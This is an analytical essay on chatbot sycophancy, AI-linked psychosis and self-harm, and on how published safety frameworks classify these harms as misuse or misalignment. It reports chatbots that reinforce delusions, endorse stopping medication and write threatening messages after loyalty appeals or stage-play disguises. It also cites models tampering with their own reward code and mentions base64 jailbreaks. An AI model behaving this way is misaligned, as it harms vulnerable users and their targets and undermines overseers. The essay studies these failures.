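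When the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the start of the same conversations, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm also rose, from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent. For GPT-5.4, every extra 100 messages raised delusional behaviour by about 4 points and lowered discouragement of harm by about 4 points, even after allowing for what the chatbot had already written. Sycophancy in the narrower sense of flattery and grand praise did not clearly change, so long conversations seem to weaken a model's protective behaviour more than they increase its flattery.

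The researchers also replayed the conversations with GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, and it behaved delusionally in only 50 per cent of cases. Part of the gap arises because they chose the worst conversations, and a second attempt at an unusually bad reply tends to be better. The replay also lacked ChatGPT's memory and system prompt, which may account for some of the rest. If so, tests like this one understate the delusional behaviour that users encounter.

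Scores also hide replies that redirect a user while reinforcing the user's delusion. In *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, published in *JAMA Psychiatry*, three versions of ChatGPT often gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate answers. A human rater in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) wrote that in one conversation GPT-5 "both redirected the user and reinforced its delusion in one sentence", apparently because it kept using the user's vocabulary.

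### How many people are affected

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates from ChatGPT's traffic that 0.07 per cent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 per cent have conversations containing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares represented roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week.

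Both numbers are uncertain. Rare conditions are hard to count automatically, because a detector that wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000 would produce a rate of 0.05 per cent even if no one were ill. OpenAI acknowledges that it tolerates false positives, that some users appear in more than one category, and that later figures may not be comparable. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a 2026 case report, adds that the analysis was not peer reviewed. Above all, the figures count people who show signs of illness while using ChatGPT. Many would have been ill anyway, and the estimates do not show how often the chatbot made things worse.

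The company also reported that clinicians who compared replies in hard mental-health conversations found 39 per cent fewer undesirable replies from the October 2025 version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, though the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

Hospital records give a far smaller number. Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center examined 215,712 people who had received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026 and classified 28 of them (0.013 per cent) as having psychosis linked to chatbot use, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). They searched the records for words such as "ChatGPT", according to the study's preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, so they would have missed anyone whose clinician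 never asked about chatbots. The true number is probably higher, but it would have to be many times higher to suggest an epidemic in that hospital.

### Do chatbots start delusions, worsen them or only colour them?

Delusions have long drawn on new technology. In 1919 a psychoanalyst described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them, and later patients had delusions about radio and television. In *Machine madness*, a report of a patient whose psychosis also involved drugs, Caldwell and Ho (2025) observe that delusions often reflect the themes of the wider society. On this view, a man who now hears God through ChatGPT would once have heard him on the radio, and would have become ill either way.

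Some clinical experience supports this. The psychiatrist John Torous expected a wave of patients after reading about "AI psychosis", but it never reached his hospital in Boston, he said in the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026). The Vanderbilt researchers, however, began their study because they had seen a rise, so one clinic's impression settles little. Besides the 28 patients whose psychosis involved chatbot use, they found another 28 who had delusions about AI but no sign of having used it, so AI was only the subject of their delusions.

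*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old with no previous psychosis or mania who became psychotic while using a chatbot heavily. A single case cannot rule out that the illness was about to begin anyway. First episodes of psychosis commonly occur in early adulthood, and young adults also use chatbots a lot.

Most of the recent psychiatric work takes a position between these two. *Characterizing the spiral*, a 2026 paper by psychiatrists in London and Germany, proposes that three features of chatbots combine. Chatbots mirror a user's way of speaking, which builds trust; they generate material from the user's own beliefs, which extends the delusion; and they avoid contradicting the user. The paper counts only the last as sycophancy and presents the combination as a hypothesis. A television can supply a theme for a delusion, but AI "may actively co-construct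 delusional ideation", according to a line from the paper quoted by Dupré (2026) in *New Paper Proposes What Really Causes AI Psychosis*. Another clinical paper, *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, warns that the cause may also run the other way, because people who are already becoming ill may turn to chatbots more.

The Vanderbilt records fit the middle position best. In 64 per cent of the 28 cases the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms, in 21 per cent it was the object of the delusion, and it rarely set off new symptoms. Yet 61 per cent of these patients were in their first episode, compared with 29 per cent of those with AI delusions and no chatbot use. Chatbots answer at any hour, and Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, suggests that people in the early stages are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them.

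The researchers noted that 24 of the 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. This is weak evidence that the model's sycophancy contributed, because more than half of the study period fell after that date and far more people were using chatbots by then. The study also covered a single hospital and used a rating scale that nobody had clinically validated, which are further reasons for caution.

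Nobody can observe how the same person would have fared with a different chatbot or with none, yet all sides' arguments depend on that comparison. Mehta and colleagues point out that flatly contradicting a delusion often fails too, so even a reply that plainly endorses one may have done no worse than contradicting it. Their two-way model counts against the view that chatbots only colour delusions, at least for those 19 users. They suggest that a clinical delusion differs from a passing odd belief mostly in how strongly and constantly the person holds it, and a chatbot that always returns to the subject could increase both. The evidence that chatbots worsen existing delusions is therefore fairly good, while the evidence that they start delusions in healthy people consists of a few cases.

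### What the users intended

Like the man with the mission and the man in crisis, most of these users had no wish to harm anyone else. Some, though, come to think about violence, and the loop makes their intentions harder to judge. Suppose the man with the mission decides that his wife is working against it and asks for help to frighten her. His request resembles the harasser's, and someone who read only that message would call it an attempt to misuse the chatbot. But unlike the harasser, who intended harm from the start, this man first came with a question about sleep and formed his intention over hundreds of messages in which the chatbot kept telling him that the mission was real.

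## What published definitions of misuse and misalignment say about the case

The man who asks for help frightening his wife is trying to misuse the chatbot, but he might never have wanted to frighten her without its encouragement. Several organisations have published definitions that could apply to this case, and those definitions classify it differently.

Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, has published unusually detailed definitions of misuse and misalignment. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out the company's plan for preventing harm from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. They divide the risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. To group harms that call for similar remedies, they sort them by features such as who, if anyone, has bad intent,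 rather than by subject, such as cyberattacks.

### Google DeepMind's four areas

Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user intentionally using an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. Using a system includes asking it for something, modifying it, or deploying it. A novelist who asks for a villain's threatening letter is not misusing the system, because the novelist intends no harm. Nor is a general who fires a missile with an AI targeting system, because the developer intended that use.

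Under one published definition, a system is misaligned if it "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developers". This definition doesn't depend on the user's intentions, so a system can be misaligned whether its user is malicious, innocent or absent.

A mistake is a fairly short sequence of harmful outputs from an AI system that did not know they would have harmful consequences the developer did not intend. The user must not have asked for or intended the harm. One example is an AI system that failed to recognise sarcasm and suggested adding glue to make cheese stick to pizza.

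Structural risks are harms that no person or AI system intends and that develop slowly enough for people to counteract them, at least in principle. They arise from interactions among many people, organisations or systems, as when AI companions distract people from human relationships. A delusional spiral can also last for months, but Shah and colleagues exclude harms that could have been prevented just by changing one system's alignment. The spiral is not a structural risk in their sense, because a less agreeable chatbot might have prevented it.

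### What it means for a model to know

Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" in a very wide sense that covers the training process as well as the system itself. The word therefore need not rule out the three chatbots, even though nobody supposes that they plotted against their users. Shah and colleagues call behaviour misaligned if its harmful outputs have "intrinsic reasons that the system designers would not endorse".

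A reason is intrinsic if the system could in principle predict it, so it must be present in the system or its training. The model doesn't have to be able to put the reason into words, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to detect it. Shah and colleagues compare such reasons to a person's unconscious biases, which affect what she says even if she can't describe them.

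The wide sense also covers a model that doesn't try to hide the harm, and one that sincerely believes a harmful action is good. In one example, a trading system earns rewards for profits and loses them only when someone catches it insider trading. The system might come to "honestly believe" that its trades are legitimate, but it would still be misaligned in the wide sense.

An extrinsic reason is a circumstance that nobody described to the model. Suppose a chatbot makes a joke about death that would normally be funny, but the user is at a funeral and hasn't said so. Shah and colleagues call the resulting harm a mistake because the chatbot could not have known about the funeral.

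The harasser, by contrast, told the chatbot what he wanted the messages for. The conversation contained everything that made the messages harmful, and the chatbot wrote them because of a habit it learned in training. Harmful and harmless requests produce clearly different patterns inside GPT-OSS, which suggests that a probe could often detect the harm as well.

Shah and colleagues divide intrinsic reasons into two kinds. One is incorrect training inputs, such as flawed data or a flawed reward. The other is flawed cognition, meaning beliefs or goals inside the model that have some other cause, such as a learning method's built-in tendency to favour some solutions over others.

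Sycophancy is one of their examples of misalignment, and they suggest a possible reason of each kind. Human raters may have given better feedback to replies that matched their own views, which would be an incorrect input. Or some part of the model may infer how the user feels about an argument, and that inference may influence the verdict without the model evaluating the argument. They acknowledge that the two kinds may be hard to separate. That is plainly true in this example, since the raters' feedback could have created that part of the model.

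They count sycophancy among the kinds of misalignment that are easier to identify and address, because the model is not pursuing a long-term goal. They worry most about deceptive alignment, in which a powerful system knowingly pursues a long-term goal of its own and disempowers people to achieve it. In explaining how deceptive alignment could arise, they also cite sycophancy as an example of human feedback rewarding a model for seeking influence.

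The paper's example of sycophancy concerns a model's opinion of an argument, so applying the definition to frightening messages is an inference, though a straightforward one. A diagram in the paper fits the case less well, because it summarises the main driver of misalignment as "The AI is an adversary", which is an odd description of a chatbot trying to please its user. The written definition requires only harm, a cause in the model or its training, and a developer who would not endorse that cause.

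### The three cases under these definitions

The table applies the definitions to the three cases, along with versions of two of them in which the user reveals less.

| Case | Misuse | Misalignment | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment, purpose stated | Yes | Yes | No, because the user intends the harm |
| Harassment, disguised as a stage play | Yes | No, if the model had no sign that the story was false | No, because the user intends the harm |
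| Self-harm, intention stated | Only if harming oneself counts | Yes | No, because the user asks for the harm |
| Delusion, mission stated | No | Yes | No, because the conversation reveals the danger |
| Delusion, no sign of illness in the chat | No | Probably not | Yes |

The harassment case meets both main definitions. Shah and colleagues allow for such overlap, writing that their areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive" and that many real situations will be mixtures. They expect combining the remedies for each area to be useful in such cases. In their example of a mixture, a misaligned AI system recruits a malicious person to help it steal a copy of itself. In the harassment case the malicious person acts first, but the definitions don't depend on who acts first.

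If the harasser pretends that the letters are for a stage play, the case counts only as misuse. The chatbot's help is not a mistake under Google DeepMind's definition, because the user intends the harm. People would naturally call it a mistake in ordinary speech, and the rougher definition of a mistake as harm caused by missing facts would allow that.

Misuse and misalignment can overlap without sycophancy. Suppose a model recognises a harmful request but complies because it had too little refusal training. Here too, the model complies for an intrinsic reason that the developer would not endorse, so this is misalignment under the wide definition. Yet Shah and colleagues list training a model to refuse harmful requests among the remedies for misuse. A paired test with and without an approval cue is therefore needed to show that sycophancy was the reason for a reply, but not to show that the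 reply was misaligned in their sense.

The self-harm case is harder to classify. Read literally, the definition of misuse covers it, because the man intentionally uses the chatbot to cause harm, the developer forbids this, and the definition does not require the harm to be to someone else. But Shah and colleagues describe their definition as similar to an earlier one of "malicious use", which concerns people who aim to undermine the security of *another* individual, organisation or collective. They also write about misuse in terms of "bad actors" and "threat actors", and few people would describe a man in crisis that way. Their reasons for separating the areas also count against calling this misuse. The remedies they propose for misuse include restricting access and responding to users who set off safety monitors, but a man in crisis needs help more than he needs to lose access to the chatbot.

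Suppose the man hides his intention and asks an ordinary-sounding question about a medicine, and the model answers it. This is not misalignment, because the model did not know of the danger. It is not a mistake, because he intended the harm, and it is not a structural risk, because it happened in a single exchange with one system. If misuse means harming others, the harm would fall outside all four areas, which may be one reason to read misuse literally.

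In the delusion case, the man does not intend harm, so this is not misuse. Whether it is misalignment or a mistake depends on how much he told the chatbot. He mentioned a divine mission and psychiatric medication, which is more than enough to show the danger. Suppose instead that he had written only that his tablets made him groggy and that he was thinking of stopping them. A chatbot that agreed in order to please him would have an intrinsic reason for agreeing, but the agreement would be dangerous mainly because of an illness he had not mentioned. It would be closer to a mistake, like the joke at the funeral. The classification is still not clean, because a careful chatbot would ask what the tablets were for, and a habit of agreeing without asking is a product of training.

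When the man asks for help to frighten his wife, his request is misuse and the chatbot's help is misalignment, as in the harassment case. The earlier replies that persuaded him his wife was an enemy are misalignment without misuse. A single conversation can therefore change category partway through, and someone who classified it by its last message would miss how the chatbot helped produce his intention.

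### Whose intent counts

Misuse and misalignment both depend on what the developer wants. That is easy to judge where a company has published rules against the behaviour, as OpenAI had. But suppose a company sells a companion chatbot and deliberately trains it to affirm whatever users tell it. The company doesn't want anyone to stop taking medication, but it fully endorses the habit that leads the chatbot to approve when a man does so. Under the precise definition, the chatbot is not misaligned, because its designers would endorse the *reason* for the harmful output, although the man comes to the same harm. Under the shorter definition, the chatbot is misaligned, because the harm went against the developer's intent.

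*Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's public summary of the plan, avoids the problem but creates another. It describes misalignment as an AI system pursuing a goal "that is different from human intentions", without saying whose intentions count. In its example, someone asks an AI system for cinema tickets and it hacks the booking system to take seats that other people already have. The intentions in that example are the user's. If the user's intentions also count in the harassment case, the chatbot is not misaligned, because it does what the man intends, but it is misaligned if the developer's intentions count instead. The summary also uses "accidents" for what the paper calls mistakes, and its definition of misuse does not mention the developer.

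The paper's plan covers only severe harm, meaning incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", and none of the three cases is that severe. But Shah and colleagues write that the four areas apply to harms from AI in general, so the definitions fit the cases even though the plan was not designed for them.

### Other ways of dividing the harms

Several other schemes are in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. OpenAI has the Model Spec and the Preparedness Framework, its policy on the most dangerous capabilities. Anthropic has a constitution that describes how its Claude models should behave, and assesses new models for misalignment. The AI Risk Repository, a database created by researchers at the Massachusetts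 Institute of Technology (MIT), classifies risks by who or what causes them and whether the cause is intentional.

| Scheme | Harassment | Self-harm | Delusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Misuse and misalignment | Misalignment, perhaps also misuse | Misalignment |
| International AI Safety Report | Malicious use | Mainly systemic risk | Mainly systemic risk |
| Model Spec (October 2025) | Harmful instructions | Harmful instructions | Misaligned goals |
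| Preparedness Framework | Outside its scope | Outside its scope | Outside its scope |
| Anthropic's alignment assessments | Misaligned behaviour | Misaligned behaviour | Misaligned behaviour |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Human, intentional | Depends on the description | AI, unintentional |

These are the most natural placements, and several are open to argument.

### The International AI Safety Report

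Bengio and colleagues define misuse as people deliberately using AI systems to cause harm. In their other two categories, malfunctions occur when a system fails or behaves in unexpected and harmful ways, and systemic risks arise from widespread use across society and the economy. Like Google DeepMind's areas, these categories can overlap and do not cover everything.

The harassment case falls under malicious use. The report's list of harms from AI-generated content includes psychological abuse, meaning content created mainly to abuse and traumatise a person. The discussion is mostly about fake images, audio and video, but frightening messages serve the same purpose.

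Bengio and colleagues discuss the manipulative effects of sycophancy in the report's part on malicious use, although a sycophantic chatbot needs no malicious user. They acknowledge there that some harms from AI influence are unintended, and that training on human feedback may reward models for manipulating people. They also cover sycophancy under systemic risks, in a discussion of human autonomy, because biased answers can impair people's ability to make informed decisions. The same discussion covers reported suicides after chatbot use and chatbots that encourage delusions. The self-harm and delusion cases therefore fit best under systemic risks, even though each harm can come from one man's conversations with one chatbot.

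Both cases could also be malfunctions. The report's examples of unreliable behaviour include misleading medical advice, which the chatbot gave when it agreed that the man should stop his medication. The same chapter defines misalignment as a tendency to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society, depending on the context. This definition is broader than Google DeepMind's and leaves open what to do when these groups disagree. Bengio and colleagues call an early chatbot that threatened a user with blackmail misaligned because it "produced outputs no one intended". The harasser intended the messages, so they don't meet this description unless the intentions that count are the developer's or society's.

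Where Bengio and colleagues place delusions in their report affects which remedies a reader finds. The section on human autonomy covers teaching people to use AI well and testing whether employees rely on it too much. The proposals for changing the model, such as training it to be truthful or to promote users' wellbeing, are in the discussion of manipulation. A policymaker who looked up delusions and read only the section on human autonomy could easily conclude that the main remedy is to change how people use AI.

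### OpenAI's documents

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec divides risks into misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions. A model has misaligned goals if it pursues the wrong objective, which might happen because of its training, because it misunderstood the task, or because a third party misled it, for instance through instructions hidden on a website. An execution error is a failure to carry out a task that the model has understood. Harmful instructions cause harm if the model simply follows them. OpenAI's examples are giving self-harm instructions and helping a user carry out a violent act.

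This scheme handles the self-harm case much more easily than Google DeepMind's. It classifies an instruction by what following it would lead to, so nobody has to decide whether a man in crisis is misusing the chatbot. One stated goal of OpenAI's Model Spec is to prevent serious harm "to users or others", so harm to the user counts as much as harm to someone else. The harassment case falls into the same category, because fulfilling the request would hurt someone.

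However, the category leaves out why the model followed the instruction. If a model helps the harasser to win his approval, the instruction is harmful and the model's objective is also wrong, so a reviewer could reasonably classify the reply as either misuse or misalignment.

The man with the mission only asks the chatbot to agree with him, so his instruction is not harmful in the same way. The chatbot's goals are misaligned if it agrees because its objective has become pleasing him, but it has made an execution error if it merely gets the facts about the medication wrong.

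The group called misaligned goals is very broad. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, which discusses an earlier version of the spec, calls the three groups reasonable but suggests splitting this one according to why the model was trying to do the wrong thing. The suggestion matters here because the group includes both a chatbot that flatters a deluded man and one that deletes all the files when a user asks it to tidy the desktop, and the two have little else in common. The three groups predate OpenAI's October 2026 rewrite.

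The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The capabilities it tracks are biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, so it applies to none of the three cases. OpenAI's Model Spec covers them instead, and its usage policies also apply to the harasser's case. In the framework, OpenAI does distinguish safeguards against malicious users from safeguards against a misaligned model, much as Google DeepMind does.

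### Anthropic and the MIT repository

In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic instructs Claude not to be sycophantic and treats a user's stated ill intent as a reason to refuse help Claude would otherwise give. The constitution does not sort harms into categories, but a Claude model that behaved like any of the three chatbots would therefore be acting against its developer's intent, which is the condition Google DeepMind's definition of misalignment requires.

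The company's alignment assessments come closer to classifying these cases. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it listed deception, sycophancy, encouraging users' delusions and cooperating with misuse as examples of misaligned behaviour. The delusion case closely matches the third example, and the harassment case is cooperation with misuse. Anthropic thus uses both labels for the same exchange, because misuse refers to the man's conduct and misalignment to the model's. The self-harm case is less obvious, but giving a man in crisis what he asked for because he begged would at least count as sycophancy.

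The list does not distinguish between a model that cooperates with misuse to win approval and one that cooperates because it was never trained to refuse. Both would score badly for cooperating, although only the first is sycophantic.

The MIT researchers instead collect risks from other people's published frameworks and code each one by the entity that causes it (human, AI or other), intent (intentional, unintentional or other) and timing (before or after deployment). The codes apply to written descriptions of risks, not to incidents, so the wording can decide the result. "People use chatbots to write threats" would be human and intentional. "Chatbots trained to please users write threats for them" would more naturally be AI and unintentional. Both sentences describe the harassment case, and a database that drew on two frameworks could contain it twice under opposite codes.

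## The arguments over which category should apply

Published definitions disagree about how to classify the harassment case. Writers on AI risk have defended four answers: the chatbot's help is misuse, it is misalignment, it is both, or the label should depend on what would fix the problem. Most had in mind chatbots that users had tricked, or far more powerful AI systems, so their arguments need some adapting to a chatbot that helps a man in order to please him.

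### Misuse

One view is that the chatbot is a tool, and the cause that matters is the person who used it. The frightening messages exist because a man wanted them. If he had asked for help with his tax return, the chatbot would have given it, and nobody would have come to harm.

*Stop posting prompt injections on Twitter and calling it "misalignment"*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, responds to people who showed off ways of making chatbots break their rules. It calls these "techniques for misuse" because clever users engineered the result and the model was not pursuing a goal of its own. The post compares chatbots to kitchenware, which nobody expects to refuse a job that its maker would dislike. It also argues that con artists regularly talk people into acting against their values, and that a grandmother who could be tricked in this way would still be aligned.

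Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar, in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, reach a similar position by asking what training can achieve. They credit reinforcement learning from human feedback with protecting ordinary users from offensive replies they never asked for, but it cannot stop a determined attacker, who can pay someone to strip the safety training out of an open model. They call it "silly" to blame a developer when a user tricks a chatbot into insulting him. In one of their examples, which is close to the harassment case, a teenager bullies someone by generating dozens of messages that seem to come from different people. They see training as one useful defence among several against casual users like this, along with monitoring by the company that runs the product.

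*AI safety is not a model property*, an essay in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter AI Snake Oil, adds that a model often lacks the facts it would need to recognise misuse. A phishing email may look like any other email, because the malicious part is the web page it links to, which the model never sees. The only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write any emails. The essay therefore recommends putting most defences against misuse outside the model, for example in email scanners.

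These arguments are convincing when the user hides his purpose or needs ingenuity to get his way. But the harasser said what the messages were for, and his only technique was to add that a good assistant would take his side. One commenter on the LessWrong post thought the category should depend on how much effort the user needs. We wouldn't call a grandmother dangerous if she would turn violent only when drugged, but we would call someone violent if mild insults were enough to provoke him. A chatbot that gives in to a single appeal to its loyalty is more like the person provoked by mild insults.

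Narayanan and colleagues also think that trained models can often pick out the morally important features of a situation about as well as a very good philosophy PhD student. If that is true of the harasser's chatbot, it had the facts and could have recognised the harm, but it wrote the messages anyway.

### Misalignment

The developer in the harassment case wrote rules against helping with threats and trained the model to refuse, but the model helped anyway. Another commenter on the post made the same point about a user who wants a bomb, arguing that the model may not be misaligned relative to the user but is misaligned relative to the company that tried to make it unwilling to help.

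*Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing advanced AI, describes sycophancy as an approval-seeking objective learned in training, "induced by the alignment pipeline itself", and argues that developers must correct the objective because better instructions will not be enough. OpenAI's response to sycophancy in April 2025 supports this, since its new system prompt was only a stopgap until it could restore an older model. But instructions can still help a good deal. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o permission to refuse, it rejected most of their requests for false drug information.

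In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, Millière blames current alignment methods for misuse more generally. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but Millière argues that this training instils only "shallow behavioral dispositions", which leaves attackers able to exploit conflicts between these norms. The harasser's remark about good assistants is a crude example, since it sets helpfulness against harmlessness.

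Some developers already include misuse in their tests for misalignment, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.8. When Anthropic and OpenAI evaluated the alignment of each other's models in 2025, Anthropic's tests covered both sycophancy and "supporting human misuse", according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*.

This practice makes sense because, as Shah and colleagues point out, researchers can assess misalignment, at least for particular inputs, by examining the model alone, whereas misuse depends on the setting in which someone uses it. For example, a tester could send the harasser's exact message to the chatbot and get the same threatening messages back. She means no harm and will delete them, so she hasn't misused the chatbot, but she has still found the fault in it.

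The weakness of this position is that it ignores the man's role. His former partner would be unlikely to accept an account of what happened to her that mentioned only a flaw in a chatbot's training.

### Both

Grace (2020) argues in *Misalignment and misuse* that bad outcomes often come from a combination of human and AI values. She imagines Bob, whose struggling business would thrive if he bought an AI system that plans business strategy. He suspects that if people keep buying such systems, AI will control everything within several hundred years, but he buys it anyway. Eventually the systems spend all the resources in the universe on making twenty-first-century businesses succeed.

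This looks like misuse, because Bob knowingly chose it, and like misalignment, because the strange values that won belonged to the AI systems. It may even be an accident by the lawmakers or developers who left the decision to Bob. Grace concludes that the outcome needed "both Bob to be a misuser and the AI to be misaligned", and she thinks this is a natural way for things to go wrong in an economy.

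The harassment case is similar in that a man and a chatbot together harm a woman who has no say. But Bob tolerates a harm that follows from the AI's goals, whereas the harasser wants the harm and the chatbot's training merely fails to prevent it. Grace defines misalignment as a bad outcome that the AI wanted, and there is no reason to think the chatbot wanted the woman to be frightened. The harassment case therefore counts as both misuse and misalignment only under Google DeepMind's broader definition, which covers harm from a learned habit.

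### Choosing the label by the remedy

Someone who has to prevent the next case may care less about the correct label than about what to do. Shah and colleagues designed their categories to help people choose remedies, and they recommend combining remedies for mixed cases. A commenter on a 2023 LessWrong post about AI risk gave an everyday example of matching the remedy to the cause. If an actor kills someone with a real gun he thought was a prop, the commenter observed, the remedy is better safety procedures, while a school shooting calls for better laws and security.

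In the post, *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger objects to dividing existential risks from AI into accidents and misuse. He thinks most of these risks are structural, like climate change, and he replied to the commenter that AI is very unlike guns. GovAI's *Thinking About Risks From AI* had already urged analysts to look beyond accidents and misuse at how AI shapes, and is shaped by, its often competitive environment. Competition matters for sycophancy too. A company that makes its chatbot more candid may lose users to a more flattering rival, so retraining one model may not solve the problem for long. OpenAI faced this pressure in October 2025, when it worried that its safer model was not connecting with users.

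Remedies also don't cleanly separate misuse from misalignment. Google DeepMind's plan includes monitoring and access restrictions as defences against both. Refusal training changes the model, yet the plan lists it under misuse. A company also cannot tell which remedy will work until it understands the cause, so it still has to answer much of the original question.

Rob Bensinger, another commenter, proposed a rule for mixed cases. If someone tries to become a dictator using an AI system he cannot control, the disaster counts as an accident, because his aims make no difference if he cannot achieve them. Under this rule, the harassment case would seem to count as misuse, since the man got exactly what he wanted. But the harm had two causes, and a company that followed the rule might ban him and leave the model unchanged.

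### Changing the user or the model

Two thought experiments help to separate the causes. One replaces only the user, with somebody who means well. The other replaces only the chatbot, with one that has the same abilities and refusal training but is less inclined to seek approval.

| Case | With a well-meaning user | With a less approval-seeking model |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment, purpose stated | No harm | No harm |
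| Harassment, disguised as a stage play | No harm | Harm remains |
| Self-harm, intention stated | Depends on what "well-meaning" covers | The chatbot does not help |
| Delusion, mission stated | Harm remains | The chatbot does not agree |
| Request to frighten a wife, after a delusional spiral | Depends on when the user changes | No harm, and perhaps no request |

In the harassment case, the harm required both the man's intention and the model's disposition. A well-meaning man would not have asked for the messages, and a less approval-seeking model would have declined to write them. This is a good reason to label the case both misuse and misalignment. If he had said the messages were for a play, a less approval-seeking model would probably have written them too, so only his intention would matter.

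The man in the delusion case already means well, so replacing him with another well-meaning man who holds the same belief changes nothing. Only a different model removes the chatbot's contribution. A healthy user would not have come to harm either, but that replacement changes the user's health and not his intention, and misuse depends on intention. The experiment therefore supports calling the delusion case misalignment alone.

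The self-harm case is less clear because the man doesn't want to harm anyone else. If "well-meaning" covers only his attitude to other people, he is already well-meaning, and the case resembles the delusion case. If it also requires him to want no harm to himself, making him well-meaning removes the danger, but only by removing his crisis. A less approval-seeking model would refuse to help him hurt himself, but he would still be in crisis and need someone else's help.

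For the man who asks for help to frighten his wife, the effect of putting a well-meaning user in his place depends on when the swap happens. If it happened just before that request, the harm would disappear. A swap at the start of the conversation, when he was asking about his sleep, would change nothing, because he meant well then too. His later intention is partly a product of the chatbot's replies.

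Researchers can roughly make the change to the model in practice. Wang and colleagues limited how much sycophancy their largest model learned, which made it refuse more pressured requests than the fully sycophantic version. The model still complied with some requests, and those replies must have had other causes. A harasser using a poorly trained but unsycophantic chatbot might still get his messages. The thought experiments also don't show how to divide the blame, because when two causes are each necessary, removing either one prevents the harm.

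### Whether the habit spreads

Some evidence suggests that sycophancy can lead to behaviour that no user wants. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models in settings where they could game the specification in minor ways, such as telling users what they want to hear. The models occasionally went on to tamper with their own code to change their reward function. Shah and colleagues attribute this to a combination of specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation. On their account, training rewarded minor gaming, and the models extended it to a much more serious form.

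The tampering was rare, the researchers had set up the opportunities for it, and the models are more than two years old. The experiment is therefore better evidence that such a habit can spread than of how often it spreads in released chatbots. Still, no user asked for the tampering, which counts against treating sycophancy purely as a weakness that bad users exploit.

Later researchers found that models can also learn bad behavior from training data that looks harmless. Blank and colleagues list several such findings, including subliminal learning, in which a model acquires another model's traits from data with no apparent connection to them. In emergent misalignment, another of their examples, training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code leads a model to behave badly on unrelated subjects. They regard OLMo 3's sycophancy as a similar effect in a real training recipe, where nobody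 had designed the data to produce it.

Their study shows how a model can become sycophantic, but not what sycophancy leads to. Wang and colleagues' experiment is more relevant to the harassment case, because training on sycophantic replies made their models refuse fewer harmful requests. The step from sycophancy to helping with harm is also much smaller than the step to tampering with a reward, since helping users do harm is still a way of pleasing them.

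### Is every successful misuse also misalignment?

If a chatbot counts as misaligned whenever it helps someone do harm against its developer's wishes, "misalignment" may seem to add nothing to "misuse". One commenter on the LessWrong post noted that nobody calls it misalignment when a person uses a deepfake model to make pornography. You could call the person and the model together a misaligned system, but that description would also fit many people using tools.

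Google DeepMind's definitions do not go quite that far, since they classify the phishing email and the disguised stage play as misuse alone. But they also classify many successful misuses as misalignment, including those that result from limited refusal training, which makes that label less informative.

A narrower rule would count a successful misuse as misalignment only if the model complied because it had learned to seek approval, not because of a gap in its knowledge or refusal training. Suppose a user encodes a forbidden request in base64, which represents data as a string of letters and digits, and the model answers because its refusal training contained nothing similar. The narrower rule would count this only as misuse. The harasser's chatbot refuses plain requests but gives in to an appeal for loyalty, so the rule would count its compliance as both misuse and misalignment.

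The line is drawn there because a gap in refusal training matters only when someone asks for something harmful, while a tendency to seek approval also affects people who mean well. The same tendency that leads a chatbot to help the harasser also leads it to tell the man with the mission to stop his medication.

The rule has awkward cases. A model might comply because it follows orders, even curt ones, without seeming to want to please. Obedience isn't approval-seeking, but it is also a learned tendency that can hurt well-meaning users, so the reasoning behind the rule seems to cover it. The rule is also hard to apply to a single transcript, because a paired test cannot identify which individual replies depended on the approval cue.

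### Is a chatbot that obeys its user aligned with him?

The LessWrong post suggests that tricking a chatbot is, in a small way, an attempt at alignment, since the user is getting a capable but unwilling model to do what he wants. By that standard, all three chatbots were aligned with their users, because they gave the men what they asked for.

What a person asks for can differ from what is good for him. In the delusion case, the man wants agreement when he needs to stay well. Li and colleagues identify premise endorsement as one pattern of sycophancy, in which a model builds on a flawed assumption instead of examining it. A chatbot does this when it discusses how best to pursue the man's mission without asking whether the mission is real.

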